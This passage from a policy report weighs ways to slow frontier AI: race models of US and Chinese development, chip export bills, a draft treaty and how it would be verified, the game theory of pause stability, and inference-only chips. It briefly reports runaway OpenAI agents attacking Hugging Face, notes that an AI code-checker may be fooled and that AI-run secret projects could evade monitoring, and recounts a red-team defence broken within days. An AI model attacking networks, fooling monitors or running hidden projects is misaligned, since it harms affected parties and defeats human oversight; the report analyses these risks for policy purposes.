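| Safety floor (25%, taken from customers) | 57% | 16% | 99% |
| 12-month pause, computing power to customers | 71% | 18% | 96% |
| Only older models may do research | 87% | 36% | 97% |
| Monthly risk ceiling | 97% | 47% | 99% |

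The last two rules lower the leader's own risk from 75% to 68% and 65% if the follower is ignored. If the follower races, they raise the world's risk above that of an unrestricted race. Both rules mostly slow the leader near the end of takeoff, when models are most dangerous, so the follower can catch up and the world spends more months with two very capable programmes instead of one. Compute floors spread the delay over the whole period, and an early pause comes when models in both countries are still relatively weak.

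The increase depends on the assumption, used in the first column of results, that the first country to complete takeoff somehow ends the danger from the other, for example through a defensive intervention. In the last column, the first country does not end that danger, and neither rule is worse than racing. Almost every policy does badly in that column, because the follower eventually goes through the same dangerous stages with less safety knowledge.

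In that case, if the leader shared its safety research and the follower adopted half of the leader's safety progress, the risk after a 12-month American pause would be 47% instead of 94%. Gan also assumes that the follower never slows down in response to the leader, although people in the racing experiment often matched their rival's last move. The percentages therefore deserve little weight as forecasts. The mechanism is more credible, and a government that adopts a risk ceiling should decide in advance what to do if a foreign rival is close behind when the ceiling starts to restrict development.

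### Whether an American slowdown also slows China

The AI Futures Project argues that an American slowdown would also slow Chinese companies, because they would have less capable American models to distil from and worse algorithms and models to steal. In Gan's equation, diffusion falls as the gap shrinks.

An American delay would take time to slow Chinese developers, because they are still months behind and could keep learning from what American companies had already built. In the six-unit example, the follower takes nearly four months to lose half of its monthly gain from diffusion. A two-month delay would hardly slow China, while a year's delay could slow it considerably.

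The argument also depends on how much China copies. American officials and companies accuse Chinese developers of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. Brookings says export controls and limited capital have left Chinese laboratories short of computing power. Both points are consistent with China being a follower that relies heavily on diffusion.

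But Gan's 81% requires a surprisingly weak follower, whose own research is only as fast as the leader's would be with 1.7% of the leader's computing power. If Chinese laboratories' own research is faster than that, the 12-month figure is too high. With the same six-month lag, a follower that gets 41% of its progress from diffusion catches a halted leader in 7.6 months, and one that gets none from diffusion catches up in 6 months.

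Open-weight models weaken the argument further. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 is one such model, and *New Chinese AI chatbot Kimi K3 rivals US leaders in the field* (Zimmermann, 2026) describes Moonshot as quickly catching up with Anthropic and OpenAI. Other Chinese developers can build on such a model even if American companies release nothing new. American laboratories can study it too, which should help them recover if they fall behind. Gan's model leaves out this flow of knowledge back to American laboratories.

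Some pacing rules could help China copy American AI. Under the AI Futures Project's nine-month waiting period, a Chinese company that obtained access to a new American model could use it for AI research before the model's developer could. A law with a long waiting period would therefore also need to control foreign access.

It is also uncertain how hard China would push if it reached the frontier first. Brookings describes China's national programmes as aiming mainly to put AI into factories, hospitals, schools and government services, though the military and security agencies want it too. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that the idea of a race may rest on misconceptions about Chinese priorities, and that American technology companies have promoted it to win contracts and avoid regulation. In 2018, for example, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting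 facial recognition could let Chinese competitors get ahead. The companies' commercial interest in the idea is good reason to check their claims, but the competition is real, since Moonshot and DeepSeek are trying to match the best American models whatever the national plans emphasise.

### Ways to lengthen the lead

The United States could gain more time for a slowdown by making it harder for China to catch up. Fist and colleagues recommend extending the US lead to allow more time to manage risks and to give the country more leverage in international negotiations. In his September essay, Amodei asked policymakers to keep advanced chips from China, stop smuggling and prevent unauthorised distillation.

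In Gan's model, cutting the speed of the follower's own research by a quarter lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 13.5. Because of diminishing returns, slowing research that much would require depriving the follower of about 44% of its computing power. Halving diffusion lengthens the catch-up time to 14.9 months. Better security at American laboratories could therefore be worth more than chip controls if China depends mostly on copying, and less if it depends mostly on its own research. Gan does not estimate the cost or feasibility of either measure.

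Amodei's November essay backs three bills, which Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, describes:

- **AI Overwatch Act.** For at least 18 months, chipmakers could not sell China chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The bill also aims to stop Chinese companies from using advanced chips remotely in foreign data centres.
- **Chip Security Act.** The Commerce Department would require advanced chips sent abroad to have location tracking or inventory monitoring.
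- **Match Act.** The United States would negotiate with allies over tighter limits on selling chipmaking equipment to China, then impose controls on foreign companies such as ASML of the Netherlands. ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines already in China.

None of the three had become law by 4 December 2026. Congressional leaders had agreed to attach them to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century, so they looked likely to pass.

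The Overwatch Act would put into law a limit on Blackwell chips that Trump already supports. His administration has been more relaxed about the H200, which is one generation older. In January it began considering licences for sales to China case by case, with a cap on volume and a 25% charge, according to *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft* (Esposito and Sergi, 2026). Beijing reportedly signalled that it would approve purchases only in exceptional circumstances, and Nvidia has since stopped selling the chip under these licences.

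Blocking sales does little if Chinese companies can rent the same chips elsewhere. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for some shipments to foreign data centres that supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. Data centre operators may also need a licence to start serving such a company with chips they already have. According to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, the Remote Access Security Act, which the House has passed, could extend licensing to the rental itself.

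Smuggling is the other large gap. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the Chip Security Act, cites an estimate that smugglers diverted 140,000 advanced chips to China in 2024, worth $5 billion to $7 billion. Nvidia and other companies had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. Yet just before Congress settled the defence package, Nvidia announced that some cloud companies outside the United States would have to install Nvidia software that locates processors.

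The three bills concern chips and chipmaking machines, and would not stop anyone from stealing a model. Gan treats diffusion as a steady monthly flow, but a thief who copied the weights of the newest American model could close most of the gap at once. The security assessments in Amodei's proposed law address this danger more directly. Companies have a commercial reason to protect their weights, but a theft would also leave everyone else less time for a slowdown.

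China can retaliate against tighter controls. It supplies rare earths that American manufacturers need for missiles and drones, and Kyle Chan of Brookings told NDTV that American data centres also depend on Chinese components. Anthropic stands to gain from controls that hold back cheaper Chinese competitors, so its support for them, though consistent with its safety argument, is weak evidence that it is willing to make sacrifices.

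### Beijing's response and the AI dialogue

The Chinese government said Amodei's September essay came from a "Cold War playbook", TechRadar reports. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and malicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance and serve nobody's interests.

The complaint has some force. Amodei wants democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible" and eventually to coordinate with China on safety, while denying it advanced chips. Chinese officials could reasonably see this as a request to accept second place. They would still have reason to want limits, since a loss of control over American AI could harm China too. If Washington refuses to trade away any of the export controls, its lead may also give it less leverage than Fist and his co-authors hope.

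China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, was more conciliatory on 13 November. According to Minh Phương in *Trung Quốc*, he called for wider cooperation on technology, including AI, but objected to politicising it and stretching the idea of security too far. His objection applies well to chip controls.

Chinese and American teams had already discussed AI alongside trade in September, in exchanges that China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called candid and constructive. On 25 September, during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a direct channel for reporting incidents. Amodei welcomed the channel. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which largely match except that the American one says "Super Intelligence", Trump's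 preferred name for AI.

On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and keeping them under human control, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). UA.News' *Treasury Secretary Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI* reports that he planned to advance the dialogue at a meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen, around the time of the Asia-Pacific summit on 18 and 19 November.

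The incident channel could be useful even if both countries keep racing. If runaway American agents attacked a Chinese network, as OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a quick warning might keep Beijing from mistaking the attack for a government operation. The exchange on testing could matter more for a slowdown, because two countries cannot agree to stop at a given level of capability if they measure it differently. But the terms announced in September and described by Bessent in November do not limit how fast either country develops AI.

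## An international pause and how it would be verified and ended

A treaty that restricted both the United States and China would remove much of the fear that caution at home lets a rival take the lead, but it would have to work even though each government expects the other to cheat. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, have drafted such a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It would bar anyone from building superintelligence until people know how to do it safely, which the researchers think could take decades. They accept that no government would sign the full text today and suggest building up to it in stages, beginning with transparency measures.

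### An early stop and a late one

The draft limits training runs by the number of computing operations they use:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| New model, above 10^24 operations | Prohibited |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty, above 10^23 | Prohibited |
| Any other run above 10^22 | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Any run below 10^22 | Unrestricted |

DeepSeek used about three times the 10^24 limit to train its V3 model. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody can predict how large a run has to be before it produces a dangerous model. People could keep using existing models. A run that needed approval could begin only after American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre had both agreed to it in writing.

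The treaty would also cover any cluster of connected chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Owners would keep their chips but would have to house them in declared facilities. Governments would register these clusters within 120 days, update the register every 90 days, and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. Factories could keep making AI chips under supervision. At realistic speeds, 16 H100s take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24, so someone with a small undeclared cluster could not easily reach the ceiling.

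Like any compute cap, this one would become less effective as algorithms improved. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year. After three years at that rate, 16 H100s could train a model as capable as today's 10^24-operation model in 27 days. The draft therefore also restricts research on better ways of training general-purpose models, ways of spreading a training run over many small sites, and better AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or self-driving cars, could continue.

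A council would govern the treaty by consensus, with only the United States and China as members at first. A technical body would coordinate inspections and propose changes to the limits. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could tighten a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

Under the AI Futures Project's Plan A, the pause comes much later. As Gan summarises it, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, halt frontier development in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. During the pause, each country declares its computing power, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and training happens only in audited clusters. Researchers work openly, whereas the MIRI draft would ban some of their work.

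The plans differ most over which models should exist when development stops. Scher and colleagues want to stop before AI can automate AI research. Once such models exist, they argue, a treaty has to regulate how people run models as well as how they train them, which requires much more intrusive monitoring. Stopping earlier is therefore easier to verify, but it is much harder to win support for. Plan A would stop later and accept the extra monitoring. In exchange, people would get several more years of better AI, and expert-level models could help with safety research during the pause, at about the stage when Bostrom expects that research to move fastest.

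### Countries outside the treaty

Under the MIRI draft, only member countries could own large clusters, and sales of AI chips to other countries would be refused by default, which gives those countries a reason to join. Non-members could still rent monitored chips in member countries. Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, could accept inspections without signing, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

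If an outsider tried to build superintelligence, members would start with sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, they could sabotage its computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. Other members would promise not to retaliate, but the outsider would have made no such promise. Under the draft, members would presume that anyone who exceeds its limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, so a country that trained an ordinary commercial model could become a target. Scher and colleagues require each action to be proportionate and let the council review it afterwards. These safeguards offer little reassurance if the offender has nuclear weapons, or if the United States or China is the one under suspicion.

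### Counting chips and watching data centres

Inspectors could track new chips from the factory, because very few companies can make the essential parts. TSMC produces around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, two or three companies dominate the fast memory that AI chips need, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. China's own supply chain is a growing exception.

Chips already in use are harder to find. A data centre with 100,000 H100s is hard to hide because of its size and its demand for electricity. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000, are unsure about 1,000, and expect difficulty below 100. Governments could trace smaller clusters through sales records and interviews with technicians, but a government that wanted to hide chips would be unlikely to search for them well. The danger depends on how many chips stay hidden,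 not on their share of the world total, so adding new monitored chips would not make an old secret stockpile less dangerous.

Once inspectors have found the chips, they have to establish what the chips are doing. They could install cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and rerun a sample of the declared work to see whether the results match. They could also limit the speed of the connections between chips, because with present methods training needs much faster connections than running a finished model. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already monitors nuclear sites with more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. AI chips would be harder to monitor than a reactor, which has one main purpose, because the same chips can switch from serving customers to training a forbidden model within a day.

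Monitoring devices built into the chips could eventually replace much of this. Scher and colleagues think secure versions would take two to five years to develop, so inspectors would at first need to work on site, and owners would have to switch off any chips that nobody could verify. Military and intelligence data centres could have lighter checks, which would make the treaty easier to accept but leave a gap where a government would be most tempted to hide a project.

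The procedure for surprise inspections has a worse gap. A country would have to admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year, but only if the council agreed by consensus. As long as the council consists of the United States and China, each could veto an inspection of itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives the inspected country no right of refusal, although no member has ever requested such an inspection. The MIRI draft partly compensates by having both countries run their own intelligence operations and giving them everything the technical body learns. A veto would look suspicious, but it would be much weaker evidence than the findings of an inspection.

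### Policing research

A forbidden experiment may need little equipment. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that researchers developed about half of the algorithmic advances in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing power than eight H100s provide. The MIRI draft leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, so a laboratory could do such work without exceeding the limit. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret laboratory would eventually want a bigger cluster.

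Scher catalogues 28 methods of verification in four groups, each in order of priority. The order reflects his informal judgement of costs and benefits, since nobody has tried most of the methods for this purpose. The first in each group are:

| What the method targets | Highest-priority method | A main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | Protecting and rewarding whistleblowers | Somebody inside has to come forward |
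| Known AI organisations | Having an AI check their code for forbidden research | Inspectors must know they have all the code, and the checker may be fooled |
| Declared chips | Checking training runs for unfamiliar methods | It misses training on secret chips |
| Spread of dangerous models | Preventing anyone from developing models that can do AI research | No test can establish the most that a model can do |

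He cites the US Securities and Exchange Commission as a model for rewarding whistleblowers. It pays informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A treaty could also offer asylum to informants and their families. Interviews, financial intelligence and sting operations would supplement whistleblowing. He also lists lie detectors, but acknowledges that scientists have not shown them to be reliable.

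The check for unfamiliar methods deserves its high ranking. Suppose a secret team used a few hidden chips to discover a much better training algorithm. To get the full benefit, the team would have to run the algorithm on a large cluster, and nearly all large clusters would be under inspection. An efficient, unpublished algorithm found there would be evidence of the secret team, even if inspectors had never found its laboratory.

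Perhaps only tens of thousands of people can advance the frontier, and most would obey a law against doing so. Scher guesses that a criminal ban would cut effort on frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, a figure he calls speculative. The ban would still give police and intelligence agencies broad powers over researchers, which he warns governments could use for political repression.

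He considers secret data centres the hardest problem, and they become more dangerous as AI gets better at research. A secret project today needs skilled people, any of whom might talk, but a project run by AI might need only chips and a copy of the model. Monitors could scan what models write on declared chips, but running a model takes relatively few chips, so the scan gives little assurance unless it covers virtually all of them. Plan A would begin its pause after AI can run such projects, when whistleblowers and interviews would detect the least. The MIRI draft was designed for a time when secret projects still need skilled people, but Anthropic reports that Claude already leads 26% of the company's AI research, which suggests that this need may not last.

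### How long a pause can hold

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan asks whether two countries would keep to a pause that neither can force on the other. Both freeze their models but continue safety research. If the follower secretly resumes development, it needs 12 months to catch up, the same as in Gan's model of a one-sided halt. Those 12 months are the leader's response window, the time it has to discover the cheating and restart.

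The later a secret programme begins during the pause, the faster it can catch up, even if everyone has complied until then, because computing power keeps doubling every six months. After 24 months of perfect compliance, the capability gap is the same as at the start, but the follower could close it in 5.74 months.

A country's incentive to cheat on a pause depends on how likely it is to be caught. Gan assigns each country a payoff of 2.5 if both comply and 1.0 if both race. If one cheats and the other doesn't respond in time, the cheater gets 3.2 and the other gets 0.6. If the leader discovers the cheating in time, it restarts development and both get 1.0. Cheating therefore has an average payoff of 3.2 − 2.2p, where p is the chance of discovery, and complying is at least as good once p reaches about 32%.

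The chance of discovery depends on the length of the window, w, and on the intensity of monitoring, m, which is the average number of discoveries a month that monitoring would make if there were cheating to find:

p = 1 − e^(−mw)

For p to reach 32%, m multiplied by w must be at least 0.383. With a 12-month window, m must be at least 0.032 per month, or one discovery every 31 months on average. With a 6-month window, m must be twice as high.

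Monitoring costs each country 27 × m in the same units as the payoffs. Cooperation is worth 1.5 more than racing (2.5 − 1.0), so neither country will pay for an m above 1.5/27, or 0.056. At that intensity the window must be at least 6.89 months. The follower's catch-up time falls below this at month 18.9:

| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Payoff after paying for enough monitoring | Better than racing (1.0)? |
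|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.49 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.70 | No |

At month 24, monitoring could still deter cheating, but it would cost more than the agreement is worth to either country.

The date moves a long way when the inputs change:

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
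|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never supportable |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader would win 60% of control in an open race, not half | 2.9 |
| The countries are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |

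Matched safety research helps because it makes compliance safer, and therefore more valuable, without making cheating more attractive. Unlike the other figures, 31.8 marks the month when Gan's game stops applying, not a point where cooperation fails. His pause lasts 36 months, and by month 31.8 a cheater no longer has time to catch up before the scheduled restart.

Plan A's pause would last 60 months. Extending Gan's equations that far gives a response window of only about five weeks by the end. If monitoring cost half what he assumes, cooperation would stop being sustainable around month 37. For cooperation to last almost the full five years, monitoring would have to cost about a sixth of what he assumes. This is a rough guide to Plan A, because his pause begins when AI can automate software engineering and Plan A's begins when it matches top experts. But it suggests that an inspection system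 good enough for the first year could be far too slow for the fifth, and that a treaty should tighten its detection standard on a schedule.

The physical part of the model, the shrinking window, is more robust than its dates. Gan says he has no evidence to guide the values he gives to survival and control. He also counts being overtaken, even temporarily, as a decisive loss. In his simulation, a follower that cheated from the first day would pass the frozen leader, but the leader would restart on schedule at month 36 and still complete takeoff first. This kind of cheating therefore achieves nothing if only finishing first matters.

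Gan also makes the clock run too fast by assuming that a cheater would use as much computing power as it would have in an open race. Under a treaty with a working chip register, it would have only the chips it had hidden. If it had hidden a quarter of its chips, it would do its own research half as fast. Counting chips therefore lengthens the response window and makes discovery more likely. A cap on chip production, which the MIRI draft permits, would slow the clock itself.

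The model also makes a pause look safer than it would be. A 32% chance of discovery is enough to make cheating unprofitable on average, but a government that cheated anyway would have a 68% chance of going undetected. Cutting that to 10% would take six times as much monitoring at the start of the pause, far more than either country in the example would pay for.

Cooperation also requires governments to fear a race neither too little nor too much. When Gan replaces the example's risks with those of his main takeoff scenario, an open race is so deadly at first that a leader who caught the follower cheating would rather keep waiting than join in, so the threat to restart is not credible. After 6.1 months of safety research, a race becomes survivable enough for the threat to work, and cooperation can be sustained from then until month 10.4. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25%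 instead of 75%, the threat works immediately, but the agreement is worth so little that it holds only until month 0.1. Both results depend on the invented payoffs, but they still count against the idea that a frightening enough risk would make a treaty self-enforcing.

### The test moratorium and the ozone treaty

The nuclear test moratorium of 1958–61 failed in much the way Gan describes. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in late 1958 while they negotiated a ban. They had no treaty, inspectors or agreed notice period for resuming tests. At the end of 1959 President Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing, though he promised to announce any resumption in advance. France, which had never joined, tested its first bomb in February 1960.

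The Soviet Union announced at the end of August 1961 that it would resume nuclear testing, and exploded a bomb the next day. Within two months it had tested the largest weapon in history. The United States answered with underground tests within weeks but did not begin a new series in the atmosphere until April 1962. The other powers could detect the Soviet explosions, but they had missed the preparations, which broke no rule. A pause on AI training would have the same weakness if a country could legally assemble data, chips and code for the day the pause ended.

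The treaty that followed in 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, where they were hard to detect from abroad. Governments kept to it for decades but continued developing weapons through underground tests. The MIRI draft makes a similar trade by exempting small training runs. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 shows the risk of prohibiting activity that nobody can inspect. It has no inspection system, and Russia's president Boris Yeltsin later admitted that Moscow had violated it.

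The Montreal Protocol of 1987 has lasted much better. It phased out the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and every country in the world eventually joined. Members restricted trade in the chemicals with countries outside the protocol, so staying out was costly. Poorer countries got more time to switch, and money to help them do it. As the science improved, members could tighten the schedule without negotiating a new treaty. When emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, rose again after 2012, scientists noticed the increase in air samples and traced much of it to eastern China, after which emissions fell.

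Some of this would carry over to AI. The MIRI draft includes a similar trade restriction and a technical body that can revise limits, and it would also regulate a concentrated industry. But manufacturers had workable substitutes for most uses of the ozone-destroying chemicals, and no country could hope to dominate the others by secretly producing them. A secret training run also leaves nothing in the air for a foreign laboratory to measure. The protocol is good evidence that rivals can sustain a restriction with adjustable limits and benefits for members, but much weaker evidence about whether they would do so when a single successful violation might be decisive.

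### Ending the pause

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examines how countries would decide that a pause had achieved its purpose. A relaxation condition loosens the limits once it is met. In the agreement he considers, members would loosen them by raising a ceiling on training compute in steps. None of the arms-control and environmental treaties he surveys includes a condition that would end the treaty once its purpose was shown to have been achieved. They mostly set a duration or rules for how a dissatisfied member may leave.

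He grades the possible conditions on how accurately they track the danger, how easily members could verify them, how much freedom they leave to governments, and how well they have worked before:

| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | National freedom | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No relaxation condition | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
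| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

The most accurate condition for ending a pause is also the hardest to write down. Scher and colleagues suggest waiting until the alignment field has years of success and an established consensus that its methods work, and until there are controls on misuse and a cautious, internationally monitored development project. Members could appoint a council of experts to judge whether these conditions had been met. But a council asked for the overall chance of catastrophe might weigh unemployment against extinction differently from the governments it advised, and few governments would let it decide for them.

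Members could give the council narrower questions, such as whether a system withstood a test attack or how many incidents had occurred, but the answers could mislead. Finke describes a system that testers attacked for 3,000 hours without finding a method that drew harmful answers to all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people found one within five days. A treaty that had made the first test its condition for relaxing the pause would have loosened its limits shortly before the defence failed. A low incident count with weak models is poor evidence that strong ones are safe, and anyone who wanted the pause to continue could cause an incident.

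Finke recommends that the pause last five years. During that time, a new organisation would work out conditions for relaxing it, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the pause by two years or let it end. He borrows the idea from the Vienna Convention of 1985, which committed countries to studying the ozone problem before the Montreal Protocol imposed limits. For AI, he reverses the order and puts the limits first, because AI moves too fast for countries to begin with study alone.

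A member could also leave earlier, with four months' notice, if extraordinary events threatened its interests. He has in mind an outsider that suddenly acquires enough chips to compete. Four months is about the shortest time anyone has taken to build a frontier data centre. If no outsider could plausibly catch up, he would leave the withdrawal clause out, because such clauses have caused trouble before. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and many members still do not accept the withdrawal as valid. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, citing threats from terrorists and rogue states.

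A notice period is useful only if inspectors stay until it ends. Otherwise a country could use the four months to prepare its restart in secret, as the Soviet Union did in the summer of 1961 before it resumed nuclear testing. In Gan's example, from about month 33 of the pause, a follower would need less than four months to catch a frozen leader, so the other members should also be free to prepare their own restart as soon as they receive notice.

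Finke's plan has a weakness in that the pause ends after five years unless it is extended. A government that wanted to race could reject every proposed condition, refuse an extension and wait. Under the MIRI draft, limits can be raised only if both the United States and China consent, so either could keep the pause going for decades after the danger had passed. Many countries would hesitate to sign that. A better compromise might be to continue the limits until members agree to relax them, but let any member withdraw if it gives notice and states its reasons openly.

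The restart needs limits however the pause ends, just as it would after a domestic pause. Five years of growth at Gan's rate would multiply computing power by about 1,000. Finke's gradual increases in the ceiling would prevent a sudden leap only if inspectors were still counting the chips when the first increase took effect.

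## Stopping production of chips that can train models

An ordinary pause is hard to verify because developers can switch the chips that run models for customers to training a forbidden model within a day. In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions proposed changing the chips. Their "hardwired pause" would prevent the training of new frontier models for perhaps ten years, according to Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*.

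In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, three researchers describe a plan in which factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and switch to inference-only chips, which run finished models but are impractical for training new ones. Owners would retire their training-capable chips as the new ones became available. With enough cooperation, some training-capable chips could stay in use at "scientific preserves", internationally governed sites for declared and transparent research.

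The main advantage of stopping production is that the pause would weaken more slowly over time. In Gan's model, computing power keeps growing while development is frozen, so after two years a cheating follower could catch up in under six months instead of 12. With a fixed stock of training chips, it would still need at least 12 months. If the agreement collapsed, both countries would have to start manufacturing training chips again before they could race at full speed.

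### What training needs from a chip

During inference, a chip reads the model's weights without changing them. Training starts with the same calculation, then works backwards from the error to compute how to adjust each weight.

Suppose a model has a single weight, w, and predicts w × x. If w is 2, the input x is 3 and the correct answer is 9, inference calculates 2 × 3 = 6 and stops. Training also calculates the squared error, (6 − 9)² = 9, and its gradient, 2 × (6 − 9) × 3 = −18, which is the rate at which the error changes as w changes. The gradient is negative, so a larger w would reduce the error. With a step size of 0.01, the chip raises w by 0.18 to 2.18, and the next prediction is 6.54.

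Training repeatedly adjusts a frontier model's enormous number of weights. The chips have to hold intermediate results until the backward calculation has used them, along with a gradient and usually two running averages for every weight. A common training method needs about 16 bytes of memory per weight, compared with 2 for running the model at ordinary precision. Training also takes about three times as many operations per token, and the chips have to exchange gradients constantly over very fast connections.

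Wesley Holliday, a Berkeley philosopher and co-author of the proposal, told Nautilus that an inference-only chip would restrict the operations needed for training. Google built its first AI chip, announced in 2016, for inference and designed a second one for training, as *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) describes. But most chips sold for inference today perform it well without being restricted to it. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) lists Google's and Amazon's chips as suitable for both training and inference.

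Inference has two stages. A chip first processes the whole prompt in parallel, which keeps its arithmetic units busy. It then writes the answer one token at a time, at a speed that depends mostly on how fast it can read memory. AI Central's *Tools For The Job* describes how Nvidia, AMD and others now give the second stage to specialised chips. The first stage still runs on general-purpose processors, which can also train models. An inference-only chip would have to be good at processing prompts in parallel without being useful for training, which makes it harder to design than a chip that only writes answers.

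### Restricting a chip to approved models

One solution is to build the model into the chip. The startup Taalas has done this with its HC1 chip, which has the eight billion weights of Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, permanently etched into it. According to AI Central's *Hardwired*, Taalas claims the chip produces about 17,000 tokens a second for each user, 74 times the speed of Nvidia's H200, though nobody had published an independent test. At the same density, a model with a trillion weights would fill 125 such chips.

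Chips whose model weights can't be rewritten are a risky purchase while better models keep appearing. The Mint article points out that a pause would remove much of that risk. But mistakes would be harder to correct, because nobody could change the weights if an approved model turned out to have a dangerous flaw.

A more flexible chip could load different models, but only those a regulator had approved. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes a related design for a chip that works only with a valid licence. The chip generates a random number, the licensor signs it with a secret key, and the chip checks the signature against a public key built into its circuits. Because the number is new each time, an old licence won't work. A similar check could cover a model's weights, although anyone who stole the regulator's secret key could approve any model.

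David Krueger says inference-only chips could not advance the frontier even if someone stole or smuggled them. *The midterms weren't really about data centers* (Krueger, 2026) describes chips that can only run approved models. Whether such chips could be adapted for training depends on how the restriction works. Software can't restore a circuit that was left out of the chip, but a restriction in software is easier to undo. In 2021, Nvidia limited how fast one of its graphics cards could mine cryptocurrency, then accidentally released a driver that removed the limit.

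Even without circuits for the backward calculation, a cheater could estimate gradients by trial. In the one-weight example, running the model again with w at 2.01 lowers the error from 9 to about 8.82, which gives a gradient of roughly −18. Testing billions of weights one at a time would be far too slow, and the faster shortcuts give noisy estimates. Neither approach works if the chip rejects altered weights, so the approval check matters at least as much as the missing circuits.

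### The few companies that could stop production

The most advanced chips depend on lithography machines that print tiny patterns with extreme ultraviolet light. Only ASML makes these machines, and shipping each one takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes. ASML depends on the German company Zeiss for the mirrors. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) adds that only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast memory that frontier chips use, and that no other company packages memory and processors together at a scale comparable to TSMC's. It concludes that governments could halt production, and that nobody today could build a secret factory for frontier chips.

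China has come closest to having the whole supply chain in one country. William Fithian, a Berkeley statistician and co-author, told Nautilus that China can build the second-best type of lithography machine but still needs foreign components. *The Closing Window* (2026) raises the more speculative possibility of a new manufacturing method that doesn't need enormous factories. A complete Chinese supply chain or a new manufacturing method would weaken the plan, and it is hard to be confident that neither will emerge within ten years.

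The hardwired pause also keeps factories open, so controlling suppliers would not be enough. Inspectors would have to check that a factory licensed to make inference-only chips made nothing else. They could compare the masks, which carry the pattern for each layer of a chip, with an approved design and examine samples of the output. Chips like the HC1 could make inspection easier because they need neither fast memory nor advanced packaging. If no inference-only chips needed them, governments could keep both out of AI chips altogether.

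### Hiding a frontier training run

Fithian estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips over four to six months. According to the Mint article, training a model significantly beyond Astra would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, and anyone doing so in secret would have to persuade the world that all those chips were being used for something else. Fithian also says that all of China has less AI hardware than OpenAI.

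Anthropic sounded much less confident in June, when it said training runs were "far easier to conceal than missile silos" (Los Angeles Times, *Anthropic calls for AI pause button to let humans take stock*, 2026). Both views can be right, because a data centre the size of Stargate is easy to see, but an outsider can't easily tell what its chips are doing. Fithian accepts that the tools for checking are still in development, but argues that they don't have to be perfect because a violation would be so large.

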